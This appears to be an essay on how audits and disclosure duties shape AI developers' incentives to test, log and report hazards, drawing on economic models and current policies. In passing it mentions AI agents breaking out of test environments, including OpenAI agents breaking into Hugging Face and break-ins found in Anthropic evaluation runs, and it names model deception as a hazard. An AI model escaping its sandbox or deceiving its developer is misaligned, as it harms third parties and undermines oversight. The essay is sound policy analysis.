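Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous reporting channels, private interviews, whistleblower protection and clear explanations of what confidentiality agreements allow. They also suggest bonuses for compliance. These should reward prompt reporting, for example within a day of an incident, because a bonus for having few incidents would discourage reporting.

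California's SB 53 already bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who report to the authorities that they reasonably believe the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But an engineer outside the safety teams who comes across a hazard might have no protection under this law, so a rule covering more employees would make it riskier for developers to conceal hazards.

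Without a trusted official channel, employees may go to the press. If the insiders who told Axios about unreleased models had gone to a regulator with audit powers, that regulator could have kept their names secret and asked Anthropic and OpenAI for the relevant records. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior management. Private interviews could therefore also reveal hazards that a developer's leaders do not yet know they have to report.

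## When audits lead developers to test less or record less

A developer can conceal a hazard only if it knows about it. If the law requires developers to report the hazards they know of, and auditors check what they knew, a developer may prefer to know less. It can skip a test, end a search early or keep no record of the result.

The earlier values show how audits create this incentive. Suppose the auditor reads the developer's records, and so cannot find a hazard that nobody has looked for. A developer that has a hazard without knowing it still releases its model on time and gains *g*, with no risk of a penalty. A developer that knows has to choose between reporting, at a cost of *s*, and concealment, with a chance *qd* of getting caught. Compared with ignorance, knowing about the hazard therefore costs the developer the smaller of

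*g* + *s* and *q* × *d* × (*g* + *f*).

The table uses 10 for *g*, 40 for *f* and 5 for *s*.

| Chance of getting caught *qd* | What a developer that knows does | Cost of knowing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Conceals | 0 |
| 0.1 | Conceals | 5 |
| 0.2 | Conceals | 10 |
| 0.4 | Reports | 15 |
| 0.8 | Reports | 15 |

Without audits, a developer loses nothing by learning of a bad test result, because it can ignore it. Audits increase the expected loss from knowing until the developer prefers to report the result, and further audits do not increase it any more. Leniency reduces *s*, but even if reporting carried no penalty, the developer would be 10 worse off than if it had never tested, because it would lose the gain from releasing on time.

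Developers also have good reasons to test, such as finding a flaw before their customers do. They may test less when the disadvantages of knowing about a flaw outweigh those reasons.

### Mandatory and voluntary disclosure

Economists have studied this problem for companies that sell risky products. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that do not know how much harm their products will do but can pay to find out. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm must publish whatever it learns. Under voluntary disclosure, it can withhold a bad result, and customers cannot tell whether a silent firm has a bad result or no result.

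Firms test more when disclosing the results is voluntary than when it is mandatory, because they can hide a bad result. They also lose sales if they don't test, because customers suspect them of hiding one.

Suppose half of all AI models have a serious flaw, and a test that costs $10 million always finds it. Customers pay $100 million for a model they know is sound and $20 million for one they know is flawed. Two-thirds of developers can run the test, and the rest lack the expertise.

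Suppose disclosure is voluntary and every developer that can test does so. A third of all developers find a flaw and stay silent, and the third that could not test are silent too. Customers value the untested models at 60 on average and the flawed ones at 20, so they pay any silent developer 40. If disclosure is mandatory, customers know that a silent developer has not tested, so they pay 60.

| Disclosure rule | Payoff if the developer tests ($ million) | Payoff if it does not | Better choice |
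|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | ½ × 100 + ½ × 40 − 10 = 60 | 40 | Test |
| Mandatory | ½ × 100 + ½ × 20 − 10 = 50 | 60 | Skip the test |

In this example, the duty to disclose flaws leads every developer to skip testing, so none has anything to disclose. The effect is weaker in Polinsky and Shavell's full model, where knowing its risk helps a firm set a better price. Firms with cheap tests therefore still run them under mandatory disclosure.

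They show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives customers all of firms' test results, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to run more tests and so publish more good results. That advantage is worth less to a safety regulator, which mainly needs the bad results. The extra tests would make AI safer only if developers privately acted on the bad results.

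The example also assumes that a bad result is useless to the developer. If the developer could fix the flaw for $25 million and prove it had done so, testing under mandatory disclosure would be worth $77.5 million (½ × 100 + ½ × 75 − 10). The developer would then choose to test, as it would whenever the fix cost less than $60 million. A disclosure duty is therefore most likely to discourage tests for hazards that are expensive to fix, perhaps including a model's tendency to deceive its developer.

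### How much depends on the assumptions

Polinsky and Shavell assume that firms can prove their results, that customers draw the right conclusions from a firm's silence, and that the government can at least sometimes find out what a firm knows. An audit would help the government find this out. They also assume that the government does not regulate testing. They say that mandatory disclosure would clearly be better if the government could regulate testing perfectly.

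An earlier model, in Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), leads to a different conclusion about testing. Shavell finds that voluntary disclosure makes sellers investigate too much, and that requiring them to disclose is desirable. According to Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, this result depends on the seller having all the bargaining power. Such a seller captures the full value of what it learns, so it has enough reason to investigate even if it must disclose. In the later model, firms usually capture only part of the value. When demand is linear, a firm that must disclose gains exactly half of what society gains from a test.

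AI developers probably capture even less of the benefit of testing, because much of the harm falls on people who are not their customers. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which would have been harmed whether or not it was an OpenAI customer. Developers therefore seem more likely to test too little than too much.

Both models also assume that firms start out knowing no more about their products than buyers do. Bar-Gill and Porat drop this assumption. They give the example of a homeowner who suspects there is water under the house and could hire a surveyor to check. If owners have to disclose any survey, those with little reason to worry may commission one to distinguish their houses from others. Those with the most reason to worry may avoid a survey so that buyers take their houses for average ones. If finding water would lead to repairs, these are also the houses that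 most need a survey.

An AI developer that has seen warning signs during training is in a similar position. A duty to disclose test results could lead safe developers to test more and developers that have seen warning signs to test less, so a rise in the total number of tests would not show that the duty was working. Bar-Gill and Porat still find mandatory disclosure better than voluntary disclosure in their basic model, but voluntary disclosure can be better when, for example, the cost of investigating differs between sellers.

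Better checks on what a seller knew can reduce disclosure. Dye's *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* studies sellers who owe buyers damages if they withhold an estimate of an asset's value. As the chance of getting caught rises, these sellers disclose less often. One likely reason is that buyers expect compensation and so pay more to a silent seller. A fine paid to the state would not have this effect.

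### How liability for harm changes the result

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product does, however careful it was. Customers expect full compensation, so they have no reason to care about test results. Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect in this case.

In the example, a flawed model is worth $80 million less to customers than a sound one. If the developer had to compensate customers for that loss, they would pay $100 million for any model. A developer that did not test would then expect to keep $60 million (100 − ½ × 80). If it tested and could fix a flaw for $25 million, it would expect to keep $77.5 million (100 − ½ × 25 − 10), whatever the disclosure rule. It would test because it would owe compensation for a flaw even if nobody found out that it knew.

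This works less well for catastrophic harm, which could exceed everything the company owns. Victims also have to discover that an AI system harmed them and identify the company responsible.

Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took too little care. Polinsky and Shavell assume that courts set the standard of care correctly, so firms meet it and never have to pay. The disclosure rules then have the same effects as they would with no liability. In real courts, however, internal warnings can help prove negligence, so knowing about a risk can increase a developer's liability. Homewood and colleagues point out that a company can reduce this exposure by having lawyers run the review, because attorney-client privilege may protect the findings.

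After firms asked for protection from punishment for what their own audits found, several American states created a privilege for confidential documents from regular environmental self-audits. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, opponents in a lawsuit could not demand these documents or use them as evidence. A similar privilege would make testing less legally risky for AI developers, but victims and regulators would lose what may be the only evidence of a hazard.

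### Safety work moves to what auditors measure

A developer can run every test and still respond to audits by working mainly on the hazards that auditors detect best. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an auditor that divides its attention between several kinds of harm and announces the division. The developer then chooses how much work to put into reducing each kind, aiming to reduce the harm that the audit exposes with as little work as possible. The auditor wants to reduce all harm, whether or not the audit exposes it.

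Each harm has a visibility score *v* between 0 and 1, which depends on how much follow-up the auditor plans and how accurate the audit's statistics are. The statistics are inexact because the audit uses differential privacy, which adds random noise to protect the people in the data. In the paper's worked example, *m* units of work cut a harm from 1 to exp(−*m*) and cost *m*²/2. The developer works on each harm until a little more work would cost as much as it saves in exposure:

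*v* × exp(−*m*) = *m*.

Higher visibility therefore leads to more work. The table compares a plan that gives three harms equal attention with one that concentrates on the first harm, which matters three times as much as each of the others.

| Harm | Importance | Harm left with equal attention | Harm left with attention on the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Second | 1 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
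| Third | 1 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Total, weighted by importance | | 4.19 | 3.97 |

Concentrating on the first harm leaves more of the other two, but it lowers the weighted total because the first harm matters most. If the second harm mattered most instead, the same plan would leave a weighted total of about 4.5, which is worse than if attention were split equally. AI auditors risk making this mistake because they can measure some dangerous capabilities fairly well but may not know which hazard matters most.

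Burnat and Davidson prove that the developer's response makes matters worse in one simple case, where there are two equally large harms, the less visible one is at least as important as the other, and the developer spends its whole safety budget. In other cases, the response can help or hurt, depending on what the auditor chose to watch. They also show that giving the most attention to the largest harm is not always best.

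The simulations use invented data, and according to the paper, nobody has tested whether real developers respond this way. The developer in the model also sees exactly how the auditor divides its attention and cannot conceal anything. An auditor of AI developers could weaken the incentive by announcing only part of its plan and changing the rest each year.

### Leaving less for auditors to read

Developers can also weaken an audit by producing less evidence. If a developer stops logging half of its agents' runs, *d* might fall from 0.8 to 0.4. With a reporting cost of 5, the audit probability needed to make the developer report a hazard would double from 0.375 to 0.75. Engineers need many of these logs for their own work, which limits how much logging a company would cut. Written warnings are easier to do without, because a manager can ask for bad news by phone.

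*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI vendor that decides how easy its system is for others to check. Customers insist on a minimum, and the vendor provides only that, because making the system easier to check would cost money and make a penalty more likely. The vendor can meet every visible requirement and still do too little to prevent harm.

In one example, the chance of harm is 0.37 if customers cannot easily switch to another vendor and nobody has independent audit rights. It falls to 0.27 if switching becomes easier, and to zero if auditors also get strong rights. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why it helps to have evidence that the vendor does not control.

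### Requiring tests and records

The most direct remedy is to require the tests. A developer then can't choose to stay ignorant, so a duty to disclose results does less to discourage testing. But choosing the right tests is hard. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not toxic smoke. A fixed list of AI tests would have similar gaps and would need frequent revision by specialists, who are scarce.

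Developers can also run a required test badly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) examined the published safety policies of 12 developers in December 2025. Nine specified when or how often the company would evaluate its models, but only seven committed the company to bringing out a model's full capabilities during evaluations. A company that doesn't try to do this can test on schedule and still learn little about what its model can do. All 12 policies also allowed for later changes, so a company could drop an inconvenient test.

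Auditors can check whether a developer ran its tests and kept the records, which is usually easier than finding a concealed hazard. Suppose a test costs 2 and has a 30 per cent chance of revealing a hazard, and the cost of knowing about the hazard is 15. Skipping the test saves the developer 2 + 0.3 × 15 = 6.5 on average. If the audit probability is 0.5 and an auditor notices a missing test 90 per cent of the time, a penalty of 6.5/0.45, or about 14, is enough to make the developer run the test, compared with the 40 it would lose for concealment.

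The check works only if the developer's promises are specific. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a policy that says a company "may also solicit external expert input", which an auditor could never find the company had broken. They suggest that policies state the conditions that trigger each step. The reviews they propose would also take senior managers' and lawyers' time, and some of that time would be the same for a small company as for a large one.

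If the auditor runs a test itself, the developer cannot avoid the result by not running the test. Running tests requires more access, expertise and computing power than checking records, and auditors can repeat only a fraction of a developer's tests. Some developers might also cut their own testing and rely on the auditor's.

The last option is to penalise missing evidence. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) shows that fines can give firms the right incentives to look for problems and correct them if the fines depend on how hard the firm investigated. A developer whose model caused harm would then pay more if it had never tested for that harm. The penalty for a missing log would have to be at least as large as the penalty for the worst violation the log could reveal, or a developer could save money by deleting the log. But such a penalty could ruin a company whose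 logging software had failed, so the regulator would need to allow for occasional gaps and prove that larger ones were deliberate or careless.

Current policies and rules contain parts of all four remedies.

| Remedy | Company policies and promises | Laws and bills |
|---|---|---|
| Required tests | 9 of 12 policies set the timing of evaluations | California requires large developers to follow their own published approach to assessing dangerous capabilities; signatories of the EU Code must define measurable risk tiers |
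| Audits of tests and records | All 12 policies describe some form of oversight | Illinois audits from 2028, largely against the developer's own framework |
| Tests run by outsiders | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised embedded evaluators | The EU's AI Office may evaluate models; the American AI Security Act (a bill) would require government tests |
| Penalties for missing evidence | None, since a company does not fine itself | Illinois can fine a developer for skipping a test that its framework promises; the EU can fine one for refusing access |

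A company that fears bad results can promise fewer tests in its framework, so audits against that framework would not stop it from testing less. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for frameworks could help if they named specific tests.

Regulators could also make developers less reluctant to find and record problems by limiting publicity. Charnock and colleagues describe an arrangement in which evaluators publish the purpose and dates of an assessment but give their findings only to the developer and perhaps a few others. If the regulator also received the findings, it could act on a hazard without an immediate scandal. The public would have to trust the regulator to act, and customers would not know to avoid the affected model in the meantime.

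### Whether AI developers have already cut testing

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that AI developers design evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch, and that competition leaves them less time to try to break it. It offers no data of its own on this, but cites a figure that fewer than half of organisations monitor the AI systems they use for accuracy and misuse. These organisations are not specifically frontier developers, and they may neglect monitoring for many reasons.

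Competitive pressure or carelessness explains the failures of 2026 better than fear of audits does. Irregular's chief executive blamed time pressure for the badly isolated tests, and OpenAI had not confirmed that its own test environment was isolated. No audit requirement was in force in the United States at the time. OpenAI may still have feared lawsuits or bad publicity, but nothing published so far shows that such fears led it to test or monitor less.

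Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs even though any break-in it found was certain to attract attention. This is evidence against the idea that developers are generally reluctant to look for problems, but it is only one case, and Anthropic may have expected others to find the break-ins anyway.

No published study appears to isolate the effect of audits on how much AI developers test or record. Even in environmental regulation, Pfaff and Sanchirico cite commentators for the claim that firms audit themselves too little because they fear what they will find.

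Competitive pressure and fear of disclosure probably reduce testing in distinguishable ways. Competition would likely shorten all kinds of tests before a launch, especially when a rival is about to release a model. Fear of disclosure would likely reduce mainly the tests whose results the developer would have to report, even when no launch is near. It might also lead the developer to put its lawyers in charge of those tests or stop writing down the results.

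If the Illinois audit duty survives, researchers could look for these changes in 2028 by comparing developers above and below its revenue threshold of $500 million. With so few developers, the comparison would be suggestive at best. It would also require a record of which tests each company ran before the duty began, which someone would have to start collecting now.
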